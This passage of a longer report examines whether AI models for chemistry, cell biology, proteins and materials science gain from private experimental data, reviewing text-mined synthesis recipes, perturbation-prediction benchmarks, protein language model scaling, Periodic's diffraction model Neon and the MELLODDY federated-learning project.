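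Chemists report some failures. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 24 new sulfides and selenides, 14 of which were stable according to calculations, and Sun and David note that none of the sulfides formed. Papers also mention partial failures, such as a sample that contained unwanted by-products. In 2025, Lee and colleagues used a large language model to collect solid-state recipes and the impurities they produced, so some of this information can be recovered without a laboratory.

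A bare record of failure is hard to interpret. "No reaction" might mean that a compound can't form, or that the furnace was too cold. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Fedus distinguished valid negative results from those caused by sloppy work, and Cubuk added that one group's negative result might turn positive if another group ran the experiment differently. A model can't learn much from a failure unless the record includes exactly what the chemist did.

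### Missing detail

Papers often omit that information even for successes. The best evidence comes from an attempt by Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley to turn the literature into a training set for making materials. *Dataset of Solution-based Inorganic Materials Synthesis Recipes Extracted from the Scientific Literature* (2021) expressed the hope that software could learn the patterns of past syntheses and predict how to make new materials. Sun, who worked on the project from 2016 to 2019, later concluded with David that models built from these recipes would be of limited use for that purpose, though he stresses that his former colleagues may disagree.

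One group's software searched 4.2 million papers and found 53,538 paragraphs on solid-state synthesis, in which chemists usually grind powders together and heat them. It could extract a balanced chemical reaction from only 28% of the paragraphs. Software errors caused some of the failures, but in a random sample of 100 paragraphs, 30 did not name all the starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction.

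Many of the recipes that survived were for the same or similar materials. An expanded set of 31,782 solid-state recipes covered only 4,855 combinations of elements, and 91.5% of the recipes were for oxides. Chemists know of 532 pairs of metals that form a compound with sulfur, but the text-mined recipes covered only 72 of those pairs. This gap matters because sulfides are promising materials for solid-state batteries, and calculations of their stability are often unreliable.

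Models trained on the recipes mostly learned chemists' habits. Half of their predicted heating temperatures were within 100 °C of the published ones, but the models explained only about 30% of the variation in heating times (on a logarithmic scale). Sun and David point out that chemists often leave a reaction in the oven overnight, so the published time may depend more on working hours than on chemistry.

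A model that imitates the literature is unlikely to suggest a much faster way to make the superconductor yttrium barium copper oxide. The text-mined set has 237 entries for it and closely related materials, and 80% use barium carbonate as the source of barium. That route usually takes many hours of baking, with pauses to regrind the powder. Sun and his colleagues made the superconductor in 25 minutes by using barium peroxide instead. A one-page article for chemistry teachers had recommended peroxide in 2001, but the software had not captured it. Peroxide is hard to weigh accurately, though, and slowly turns into carbonate in air.

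Other details never reach a paper. Chemists told Sun that compounds called oxynitrides can be easier to make in winter than in summer, and that the way someone grinds a powder by hand can affect how well a battery material performs. These anecdotes help explain Fedus's remark that the sentence "we synthesised this material" hides about a million degrees of freedom, though the number is rhetorical. The unreported choices are a practical problem because nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

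The Berkeley recipes led to a discovery, although not through a trained model. Sun reasoned that a chemist who publishes a strange recipe has probably tried the ordinary one and failed. Among the strange recipes, he found one in a paper on an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. When all three ingredients were heated together, the strontium and molybdenum formed a stable by-product that spoiled the sample. Sun and his colleagues calculated that forming this by-product used up 93% of the energy available to drive the reaction. The paper's recipe avoided this by combining the strontium and iron first, which used only 25%.

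Sun's team found 20 similar cases in the dataset and proposed a general rule. Powders react two at a time, so a chemist should choose ingredients that save most of the energy for the final step. The team tested the rule on 35 known materials in a robotic laboratory, and the recipes based on it often beat the standard ones. Several of the best ingredients did not appear in the text-mined recipes at all. The team drew a good hypothesis from the published record, without training a model on private data, but needed new experiments to test it, as the feedback claim would predict.

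Sun and David doubted that a language model could reason in this way, but they were writing in 2024 about models of the GPT-4 generation, which had no direct access to the necessary energy data. Today's agents can query databases that contain it. Sun and David's criticism of the recipes holds up better, because a stronger model can extract more recipes from the same papers but can't change how conservatively chemists chose the experiments in them.

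### New experiments or better records

Much of the missing data already exists. Fedus himself said in an interview with Midha, republished by The Cognitive Revolution, that it is "siloed across all of these advanced industries", and pharmaceutical companies have pooled some of theirs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that laboratories give AI agents secure access to their old notebooks. It also argues that agents could extract and annotate public data now scattered across PDFs and download portals. Google DeepMind builds such agents, so it has an interest in this answer. Still, the computing cost is no longer a serious objection. In 2024, Sun and David estimated that one training pass over their 53,538 synthesis paragraphs would cost about $170. Getting access to the papers and having experts check the results were harder.

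Google DeepMind accepts that general models lack tacit knowledge, the craft scientists acquire through years of practice. Its partial remedy is for scientists to write "skills", which are often simple text files that tell an agent how to carry out a task. A chemist can use a skill to pass on a trick they can describe, but not the effect of summer humidity if nobody in the laboratory has noticed it.

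If every laboratory had always recorded its conditions and shared all its results, there would be much less conflict between IC50 values, because researchers could convert them or compare only those measured under the same conditions. Most of the missing results from failed experiments would be available too. These are defects of recording, and some can no longer be repaired. Nobody can recover the humidity on a particular day in 2005, for example, so chemists will have to repeat the experiments that matter most.

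Even perfect records would leave gaps where nobody has done the experiments, such as the unmeasured nitrides and the reactions chemists avoid out of habit. Only new experiments can fill those gaps. But the audits support careful measurements of neglected compounds and modest random samples of untried reactions. None shows that a model needs the large volumes of data the training claim calls for, although they weren't designed to test that.

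Autonomous laboratories suit this work because they can log every setting and keep every failure. Sun and David expect them to produce more high-quality synthesis data within a few years than all the recipes published so far. Other scientists could keep better records too, and some have long done so. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, write that data researchers collected and curated, often over decades, made AI breakthroughs in their fields possible. The best-known case is the public archive of protein structures behind AlphaFold. Most synthetic chemists have had little reason to do this, since journals will accept just the recipe that worked. A company can require full records from its own robots and staff, which gives it a practical advantage for as long as journals and funders don't require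 them of everyone else.

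## How much more data helps, and of which kind

Researchers measure how much a model gains from extra data by training versions of it on different amounts or kinds of data and giving every version the same test. They have done this most thoroughly in cell biology, where the datasets are largest, and to some extent for proteins. In materials science, the extra data has mostly come from computer calculations. Almost all the models studied specialise in one science, so the results are good evidence of how more data affects a model that depends on it, but weak evidence about whether a general model needs extra data.

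### Counting cells and counting experiments

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in one cell by counting the RNA copies the cell has made of each. An observational dataset records cells as they are. To make a perturbation dataset, experimenters change something, such as turning down one gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR or adding a drug, then measure how gene activity changes. Both kinds have grown quickly. The review *Virtual cells* lists scBaseCount, a public collection of more than 502 million cells from 27 organisms, and Tahoe-100M, which covers 100 million cells exposed to drugs.

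Counts like these exaggerate how many different experiments a dataset contains. According to Xaira Therapeutics' *X-Cell* (2026), the company's X-Atlas/Pisces collection has 25.6 million perturbed cells. They come from about 91,000 combinations of a perturbation and a cell type, or roughly 280 cells per combination. Sequencing four times as many cells would halve the random error in each average response but wouldn't add any new responses. The collection's seven contexts also overlap, since two are the same T cell line, at rest and stimulated, and two start from stem cells.

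### Seven deep models against simple sums

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effects of genetic changes on a cell. Five were foundation models, pretrained on data from large collections of cells.

One test used a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had switched up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. Their simplest rival used no pairs at all. For genes A and B it predicted

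y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

where y is the activity of every gene and y(0) is its value in unperturbed cells. In other words, it added the two separate effects together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

The sum can't predict interactions, in which two changes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. Interactions are a large part of why biologists want such models. The data contained 5,035 of them out of a possible 124,000, but no model identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change in the cell.

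In a harder test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. None of them consistently beat a small linear model or a baseline that always predicted the average of the training responses.

The most useful result for the training claim is that changing the kind of data improved the linear model's predictions, even though the method barely changed. Given descriptions of genes that foundation models had learned from observational collections, the model did only slightly better than with random descriptions. It consistently beat every other method in the comparison when it was trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line.

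Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But they asked the models' developers to check their code, and *Systema*, which covered ten datasets, also found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods.

### Where more cells stop helping

*Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026) reports 6,400 experiments on 400 models pretrained on cells from a collection of 22.2 million. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the number of cells that developers now use. Language models improve predictably with more data, but these models showed no clear scaling law. *Assessing Scale and Predictive Diversity in Models for Single-Cell Transcriptomics* found that larger collections made models in the Geneformer family better at predicting hidden genes, their training task, but not consistently better at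 the tasks biologists care about.

A model that is too small to use more data will also level off. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, tested this by varying model size and data separately. Their models learned to predict cells of a given type from other cells of that type, and the error followed

L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

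where N is the number of adjustable weights and D the number of cells. In their smallest model, with 1.31 million weights, the middle term is about 0.23 however many cells the model sees. In the largest, with 83.9 million, it is below 0.01. Going from 38 million to 362 million cells cuts the last term from about 0.20 to 0.06. An exponent of 0.57 is far from Cubuk's hopeless case, since it takes only about 3.4 times as many cells to halve that term. So there is a data scaling law after all, at least for the training task, and some of the earlier plateaus may be the fault of small models.

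But Sharipov and colleagues also tracked their model's error on unperturbed cells from a benchmark for predicting perturbations. It fell for the first few hundred training steps, then rose for the rest of the run, while the error on the main collection kept falling. They suspect that the main collection's broad mix of tissues crowded out what the model had learned about the benchmark's narrower set of cells. They have not yet tested the model on perturbations, but this is a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes that observational data will suffice if there is enough of it.

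Observational pretraining can still help when labelled data are scarce. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* found that pretrained models rarely beat classical methods without further training, but helped when researchers had just one labelled cell of each type, as someone studying a rare disease might.

Variety seems to matter more than the number of cells, though the best direct comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of variety. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, trained two Geneformer models of the same size on the same amount of data, one from a 2021 collection and the other sampled from a newer collection with a wider range of tissues and diseases. The model trained on the newer data had lower error. But newer instruments also detect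 more genes in each cell, so better measurement may explain part of the improvement.

*Position: Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* (2026) argues that virtual cell models fail mainly because their data covers too few biological contexts, and that more data from the same sources won't fix this. *Position: Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* offers a different explanation for some plateaus, which is that a test may no longer distinguish the leading models when they all classify 85–95% of cells correctly. This criticism is fair for cell classification tests but much weaker for perturbation tests, where scores are still low.

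### Have newer models overturned the result?

On some measures, newer models have outperformed linear baselines or earlier methods. *STRAND* (2026) describes a deep model that predicts responses distinct enough to match to the right perturbation. It scored 7.11–7.23 on a scale where chance is 5.0, while a linear baseline stayed at chance in every cell line. *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* reports that State, a model trained on more than 100 million perturbed cells, improved on earlier methods by more than 30% at a similar task. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its model outperformed earlier deep models in every setting tested.

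These gains are compatible with the negative findings. A method that always predicts the average response can have a small error, because many perturbations have similar effects, but it can't distinguish one perturbation from another. A drug company that needs to know which gene to target would care more about distinguishing them. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out".

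Even so, simple methods often match or beat more complex ones. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a basic linear model beat every deep model tested on a standard set of gene perturbations. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), a new model beat several simple baselines on pairs of genes, but adding the two genes' separate effects remained competitive. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which models had to infer a perturbation from the cell state it caused. Three established models did little better than chance on a cell line absent from their training data, though they were designed for the reverse task of predicting the state from the perturbation.

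*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers the best explanation of these mixed results. The models it examined were reliable when the true response was close to one in their training data, and poor otherwise. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how many test responses are close to one in the training set. *The Delta Gap* reports that a method that copied the responses of the training perturbations it judged most similar scored 0.211, and would have scored 0.592 if it had always picked the right ones.

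Public text may help find such neighbours. In one dataset examined in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), a method that represents each gene by a language model's encoding of a written description made the best predictions for the genes that responded. But no model did well on the largest dataset, which covered perturbations across the genome.

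### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual blind challenge in this area. For the 2025 contest, it measured about 300,000 stem cells after turning down 300 genes one at a time. It gave entrants some of the results and kept the rest for the test. More than 300 teams made final submissions. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. Almost all had a larger average error than the baseline, although the scoring gave teams little reason to reduce that error. The winner, BioMap Research, combined a pretrained model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. A regression model first described in 1970 came 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

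The 2026 contest was a better test of large datasets. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set out the task of predicting responses in cell lines where entrants had seen no perturbations. Arc supplied no training set, and teams could use any data they liked, including their own.

Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, won the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). AiSeek's *Illumina’s BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) reports that Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of CRISPR changes in more than 200 cell lines. The top seven teams all looked for their answers in real experiments, according to DeepTech's headline.

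This is the strongest evidence so far that a very large perturbation dataset helps. But Illumina also used a new algorithm, and a contest result can't show how much the data and the algorithm each contributed. A fair test would train the same algorithm on, say, a tenth of the atlas, once by removing cells from every cell line and once by removing nine in ten cell lines. If the second version did much worse, that would indicate that the benefit comes from the variety of cell lines.

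### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as a text model predicts words. Public databases contain many protein sequences because sequencing is cheap. These sequences come mostly from working proteins, since organisms with badly damaged proteins tend to die out. Developers can therefore use the probability that a model gives to a mutant to guess how well the mutant works.

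The best-known models of this kind belong to the ESM series, which began at Meta. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that these models improved as they got larger and that their training error followed a power law. It says that further growth should help.

Extra sequences have been less dependable for predicting what a mutation does. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) studied AMPLIFY, another family of models, because its developers had trained one version on each year's public sequences from 2011 to 2024. They compared the 14 versions' predictions with laboratory measurements from 213 datasets, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The average score rose and fell from year to year, with a high of 0.38, and dropped between 2018 and 2021 even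 though the database gained about a billion sequences.

Laboratory measurements made much more difference. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to 10% of the measurements in each dataset, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining measurements rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. These figures are inflated because the training and test data could include different mutations at the same position in a protein. More measurements still helped steadily when the team tested only on positions that were not in the training data, whereas using sequences from a later year did not.

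Sequences did help with one enzyme, β-lactamase, which protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics. The correlation rose from about 0.25 with the earliest models to more than 0.6 with later ones. A regression trained on a single laboratory dataset scored about 0.6 with any year's model, so one experiment helped about as much as a decade of public sequencing. However, the four β-lactamase datasets covered nearly the same mutations. The regression was partly predicting repeat measurements of mutations in its training data, which is much easier than predicting the effects of new ones.

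Proteins with many known relatives generally gained the most from later data. The public database has become more repetitive, as newly added sequences increasingly resemble old ones. Spinner and colleagues don't think sequence data has reached its limit, and they may be right. All the AMPLIFY models they compared had about 120 million weights, so the objection Sharipov and colleagues raised about small models of cells could apply here too.

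### Materials data from a computer

Materials scientists can generate training data by computation, without a physical sample. The usual method, density functional theory (DFT), applies quantum mechanics approximately to a crystal. A program starts with the type and position of each atom and an initial estimate of how the electrons are spread around them. It calculates the forces that this arrangement of atoms and electrons would exert on an electron, then where electrons would settle under those forces, and repeats until the answer stops changing. This gives the crystal's energy and the force on every atom. The program then moves the atoms until the forces on them disappear. If the final energy is lower than that of any mixture of competing compounds made from the same elements, the program labels the crystal stable.

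Google DeepMind built GNoME on such labels in 2023, and Cubuk, now at Periodic, was one of the researchers. *EmpireDB* (2024) describes how GNoME began with about 69,000 materials from a public database. It generated new candidates by altering known crystals and by random search, and neural networks estimated their energies. The researchers then checked the promising ones with DFT and trained the networks on the results before the next round. This is active learning, in which a model's predictions help determine what data it gets next.

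*Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) counts about 2.2 million new structures from GNoME, of which around 380,000 are highly stable. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) calls all 2.2 million stable and adds that they include more than 45,000 new structural types. The difference may depend on which alternatives each structure is compared with, since a structure can be more stable than every previously known alternative but less stable than another of GNoME's discoveries. On either count, repeatedly predicting structures and checking them greatly enlarged a public dataset without laboratory experiments.

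Later work has made more use of the forces. One DFT calculation on 20 atoms gives 60 force components as well as an energy, and a model trained on enough of these calculations can predict how atoms move in a small fraction of the computing time DFT needs. Meta's Open Materials 2024 dataset contains more than 110 million DFT calculations, many of them on distorted structures, from which a model can learn what happens when atoms are out of place. *Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database* (2025) used one of these interatomic models, MACE, alongside DFT to look for battery materials.

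Simulations could not fully replace experiments in the enthalpy study by Reents and colleagues. Better simulations removed more of the error than the correction fitted to measurements did, but only experiments could reveal the remaining error.

A dataset of millions of structures doesn't show what each one is useful for. *Energy-GNoME* (2024) used models trained on smaller, specialised datasets to search the GNoME structures for useful energy materials. Those models were reliable only for structures similar to those in their training data, a limitation the cell models also have.

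### What the calculations leave out

A standard stability label describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't include which powders to mix, how hot to make the furnace or how long to wait. Calculated energies can help researchers choose ingredients, as Sun's work on by-products showed, but they can't reveal that a powder needs finer grinding.

Real crystals are also disordered. Two metals may share the same set of positions at random, but a standard calculation must assign each position to one metal. Random half-and-half mixing lowers a crystal's free energy by kT ln 2 for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin that is about 60 meV, or 30 meV per atom if half the atoms occupy shared positions, which is more than the 25 meV per atom that Reents and colleagues used as their threshold for stability. An ordered structure could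 therefore look stable in a database when a chemist who tried to make it would get the disordered version. Researchers can correct for mixing, but only if they know which positions the metals will share, and experiments are often the surest way to find out.

### Which kind of data is worth collecting

A laboratory can spend extra funding on more measurements of the same kind, a wider range of samples, deliberate interventions or better instruments. The evidence most clearly favours interventions, provided they are relevant to the problem. In the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, perturbation data from another cell line helped, while observational data barely did. Similarly, protein measurements were more useful than additional years of sequence data.

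Suppose two genes are always active together in ordinary tissue. Gene A might control gene B, B might control A, or a third gene might control both. Another hundred million ordinary cells would show the same pattern, but turning down A and seeing whether B changes could rule out one explanation. This supports Cubuk's advice to train on data close to the problem.

The evidence for variety is nearly as strong, though it comes from less well controlled studies. Measurement quality is the least tested of the four, because the large cell studies seldom vary it separately. The best evidence for careful selection is still Jia and colleagues' study of randomly chosen reactions.

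However, variety can be expensive. Turning down each of about 20,000 human genes in 200 cell lines would produce 4 million responses, which would take more than a billion cells at Xaira's 280 cells per response. This makes the training claim's requirement for large volumes of data look more reasonable. But a laboratory needn't measure every response. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* includes an inexpensive way to estimate, before an experiment, whether a predicted response is close to anything in the training data. A laboratory could skip many of the responses that its model probably predicts well and measure the ones that look unlike its training data.

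## Models compared with and without private experimental data

A more direct test of the training claim compares a language model trained on private measurements with models trained without them. Periodic made such a comparison in September 2026, when it announced Neon, its first model. Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which chemists use to identify what they have made.

### What a diffraction pattern shows

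The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced planes. When X-rays hit the crystal, the waves reflected from neighbouring planes cancel out at most angles. At a few angles they reinforce each other, and the detector records a peak. In the simplest case, Bragg's law gives those angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. Instruments usually report 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. A common X-ray source has a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so a peak at 30° means the planes are 2.976 ångströms apart, and a peak at 30.1° means they are 2.967 ångströms apart. *CrystalXRD-Bench* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that misreading an angle by 0.1° can be enough to assign a peak to the wrong planes.

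Each compound has its own set of peaks, so chemists can identify a sample by comparing its pattern with those of known compounds. The reference collection from the International Centre for Diffraction Data (ICDD, 2019) has more than 1.1 million entries. If the sample is a single well-crystallised compound already in the collection, finding the match is often easy.

Powder from a furnace is usually a mixture. It may contain the intended compound, one or two by-products and some of the original ingredients, all with overlapping X-ray diffraction peaks. If a database lists 200 compounds that the ingredients could form, there are about 1.3 million ways to choose three of them. Software can discard most combinations quickly, but a small peak might still fit several of the rest. *SimXRD-4M* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how grain size, temperature and the instrument also blur the peaks,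 so two close ones can merge.

A new compound is harder still, because the database has no pattern to match. The tiny crystals in a powder point in every direction, so the measurement loses much of the three-dimensional information a single large crystal would provide. MIT News reports that researchers have patterns for thousands of materials whose structures nobody has solved. Analysis by hand can take hours even for routine samples, according to *我国自主研制智能衍射分析工具MatDiffract正式上线* (朱, 2026).

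A robotic laboratory that runs day and night can't wait hours for each answer, and it can't tolerate many wrong ones. If the software mistakes a by-product for the intended compound, it will plan the next experiment as if the intended compound had been made.

### Neon against the general models

Neon has about 1 trillion weights. Periodic trained it on a mixture of scientific literature, code and its own experimental data, then applied reinforcement learning, according to *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易). The final training run used at most 1,300 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is few by the standards of the leading AI companies.

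Periodic tested Neon on FrontierXRD, 134 diffraction problems that Periodic chose because experts find them difficult. Every model used the same scientific software, which Periodic also built. Neon solved 55.3% of the problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40%. GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon, though NetEase doesn't report its score. Neon cost a little over $4 per problem at its highest setting, while the other two each cost more than $7. Per solved problem, that is roughly $8 for Neon and at least $18 for Claude.

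Neon's lead over Claude is probably not due to chance. With 134 problems, the margin of error on a gap between two such scores is about 12 percentage points, and this gap is about 15. The margin would be smaller if it accounted for both models attempting the same problems. Neon's lead over Astra can't be assessed in this way without Astra's score.

Giving every model the same software was a good decision, because software strongly affects the success rate. At a similar cost per problem, a set-up with Periodic's tools solved 3.8 times as many problems as one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with standard diffraction tools. If both set-ups ran the same model, better tools made a much larger difference than switching from Claude to Neon, which multiplied the success rate by only about 1.4. Building such tools takes expertise, but a company can give them to any general model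 without training it on private data.

Periodic also tried to rule out memorisation. It prepared another 198 problems and removed every chemical system (combination of elements) in them from Neon's training data. Neon still beat the leading general models, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, although Periodic acknowledges that these problems were easier than FrontierXRD. If the new problems came from the same instruments and furnaces as the training data, the test does not show whether Neon would do as well with another laboratory's samples.

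The comparison can't show how much the private data contributed, because Neon differs from its rivals in too many other ways. It started from a different model, and Periodic also trained it on extra scientific literature and used reinforcement learning aimed at this kind of work. Isolating the data's effect would require comparing Neon with a copy of its starting model that had all the same training except the private measurements. 机器之心 reported that Fedus told an interviewer that machine learning systems are good at whatever people train them to do. On that view, a model trained for months to read diffraction patterns should beat models that had much less of this training, whether or not the patterns were private.

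Periodic could learn more from the growth of its training corpus, which it says is doubling every month. If Neon's failure rate, now 44.7%, followed a power law in the amount of data, three more doublings would reduce it to about 24% with an exponent of 0.3, but only to about 40% with an exponent of 0.05. Three months of results could therefore help show whether more data of this kind is worth collecting. But the corpus also contains literature and code, so Periodic would have to increase only the experimental part to isolate its effect.

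### How much could public patterns teach?

General models were weak at a simpler diffraction task a few months before Neon appeared. Xu and colleagues at Alibaba took 250 crystals from ten public databases and simulated a diffraction pattern for each. They gave seven models a graph of the pattern, the chemical formula and a file describing the crystal's structure, and asked them to name every set of atomic planes that contributed to the highest peak.

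The best model, GPT-5.4, gave exactly the right answer for 37.6% of the crystals. Xu and colleagues also gave partial credit, dividing the number of correct planes a model named by the number of distinct planes in its answer and the true answer combined. If the right answer is planes A and B and the model names only A, it scores 0.5. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.59, and the other six models all averaged below 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.21, partly because 35 of its replies were in a format the marking program could not read. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 84% of the correct planes on average, but largely because it named about five sets of planes per crystal, when the true average was 2.5.

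The difference between 37.6% and Neon's 55.3% does not measure the value of private data. Xu and colleagues used clean simulated patterns of single compounds and supplied each structure, whereas Periodic's problems involve messy samples, and working out the structures is part of the task. The general models in Periodic's comparison were also newer and had specialised software.

The Alibaba benchmark is more useful as evidence about why a general model fails. The models it tested either misread the graph or got the calculation wrong. They weren't missing any facts, because an ordinary program can calculate the answer from the structure file, which is how Xu and colleagues prepared the answers. A few lines of code could fix many of these errors, and so could training on simulated patterns, which researchers can produce in almost any quantity.

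Many such patterns are already public. Rincón, González and colleagues (2025), in *A new benchmark for machine learning applied to powder X-ray diffraction*, released simulated patterns for 467,861 structures from an open database because most existing datasets for the task were private and not varied enough. Cao and colleagues had earlier released an even larger simulated collection, explicitly to relieve a shortage of training data. The model that MIT News describes was trained on a database of more than 150,000 materials and then used on unsolved powder patterns.

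Specialised software is also improving without data from a robotic laboratory. In June 2026, Chinese research institutes released MatDiffract, which identifies the compounds in a mixture and automatically refines the match. It relies on the Atomly database, for which the developers have produced data on more than 350,000 inorganic crystals, according to 朱. Comparing Neon with a general model that can call such a program would be a more demanding test than comparing it with one that has standard tools.

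Simulated patterns can leave out problems that occur in real samples. Crystals may lie flat in the sample holder instead of pointing in random directions, which makes some peaks too high and others too low. A sample may also contain a by-product nobody thought to simulate. Programmers can add random distortions to imitate only the problems they know about. A model could learn about the others from real measurements, which is the best reason to expect Neon's private data to help.

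Real patterns are harder to label for training, though, because a chemist has to work out what is in the sample, whereas a simulated pattern is computed from a known crystal. Periodic has an advantage because it knows which powders went into the furnace and how hot the furnace was. The product can only contain elements that were in the powders, the container or the surrounding gas. But a general model could also be given this information in its context along with the pattern, so the information's value doesn't depend on training either.

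### Drug companies that train together

Drug companies have run a much larger experiment on the value of private measurements. Between 2019 and 2022, ten of them, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained models together in a project called MELLODDY. They wanted to learn from one another's test results without revealing those results or the compounds tested.

The method they used is called federated learning. Each company keeps its data on its own computers and trains a copy of the same neural network. The network has a shared part, which turns a molecule's structure into a useful description, and a private part, which uses the description to predict the results of that company's own tests. After each round, every company calculates how the shared weights should change to reduce its errors. The update to the shared weights is

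w_new = w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀)

where w stands for the current weights, each g is one company's proposed change and η sets the size of the step. Encryption lets the central computer see only the sum. The private parts never leave the companies.

This arrangement avoids some of the problems with pooled IC50 values that Landrum and Riniker described. If two companies test the same enzyme under different conditions, each has a private part of the model for its own test, so neither has to treat the other's numbers as directly comparable.

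The project covered more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, roughly nine times as many compounds as ChEMBL. As a baseline, each company trained a similar model on its own data alone. All ten companies got better predictions overall from the joint model, but the gains were modest, typically a few per cent. Adding more data continued to help, with diminishing returns.

The gains were clearly larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body processes a drug. That makes sense, because a rival's data is most useful when the rival has run the same tests. Almost every drug company measures how quickly liver enzymes break down its compounds, while only a few may be working on a particular cancer target.

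MELLODDY is good evidence that other companies' private measurements contain information a company's own data lacks. Because the network and training method stayed nearly the same, it isolates the effect of extra data much better than Periodic's comparison does. But every company already had a very large private collection, so the study measured the value of adding nine more collections. It did not include a model trained only on public data, and its networks were specialised predictors, not general language models. The diminishing returns are also a reason to doubt that a growing private corpus will keep improving models at the same rate.

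AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other companies are now trying something similar with protein structures. They are jointly fine-tuning OpenFold3, an openly available model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, again without sharing their data with one another. The public archive has few structures of proteins with some kinds of drug-like molecules attached, and companies have thousands more from past projects.

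OpenFold3 before the private training is a natural baseline because anyone can run it. But better predictions of the companies' own structures could come from information the public archive lacks or simply from concentrating on drug-like molecules. To tell these apart, the organisers would also have to fine-tune OpenFold3 on the public structures that most resemble the private ones, and test all three versions on proteins from a company that contributed no data.

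A blind challenge comes closer to a neutral test. OpenADMET, an open-science project, and the biotechnology company Expansion Therapeutics organised the OpenADMET-ExpansionRx challenge, in which entrants predicted ADMET properties measured in the company's drug programmes. These properties describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a compound, and whether the compound is toxic. An entrant that had data from a consortium led the rankings.

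The leading entrant did not choose the problems here, unlike the company that built the model in Periodic's comparison. The result also fits MELLODDY's finding that shared data helps most with this kind of property. However, as with Illumina's win in the Virtual Cell Challenge, the entrant may have had better modellers, or its data may have covered similar molecules. One win is also weak evidence that the lead would last.

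### Private records without training

A company can benefit from private records without training a model on them. In a June 2026 study, researchers gave an AI agent access to proprietary records while it worked, and it covered 96% of a reference set. The two comparisons without those records covered 25% and 38%.

That is a far bigger gain than MELLODDY's, but the two studies measured very different things. The records were competitive intelligence (information about what rival companies are doing), and the agent's task was to find as much of it as possible. An agent that can search a good private list will usually beat one that must compile the list from public sources. If the reference set drew on the same records, a score near 1 would be even less surprising.

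The study therefore doesn't test the training claim. It involved no training or laboratory experiments. Without a model trained on the records to compare with the agent that looked them up, it can't confirm or refute Fedus's view that training gives a model a deeper understanding. It does show that private information can make a large difference even when the model's weights don't change, which supports part of the ownership claim, at least for facts that a user can look up.

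A searchable diffraction database could give a general model the patterns of particular by-products, but it would help much less with judging whether a small bump is a real peak.

### How to separate the explanations

An improvement after training on private data could have at least three causes. The data may contain *new information*, such as the unpublished pattern of a by-product. They may be unusually *similar to the test data*. For instance, if a misaligned instrument shifts every peak by 0.05°, a model trained on its output can learn to correct the shift, which helps only in that laboratory. Or the improvement may come from *ordinary specialisation*, through practice at the task that public or simulated examples could also have provided.

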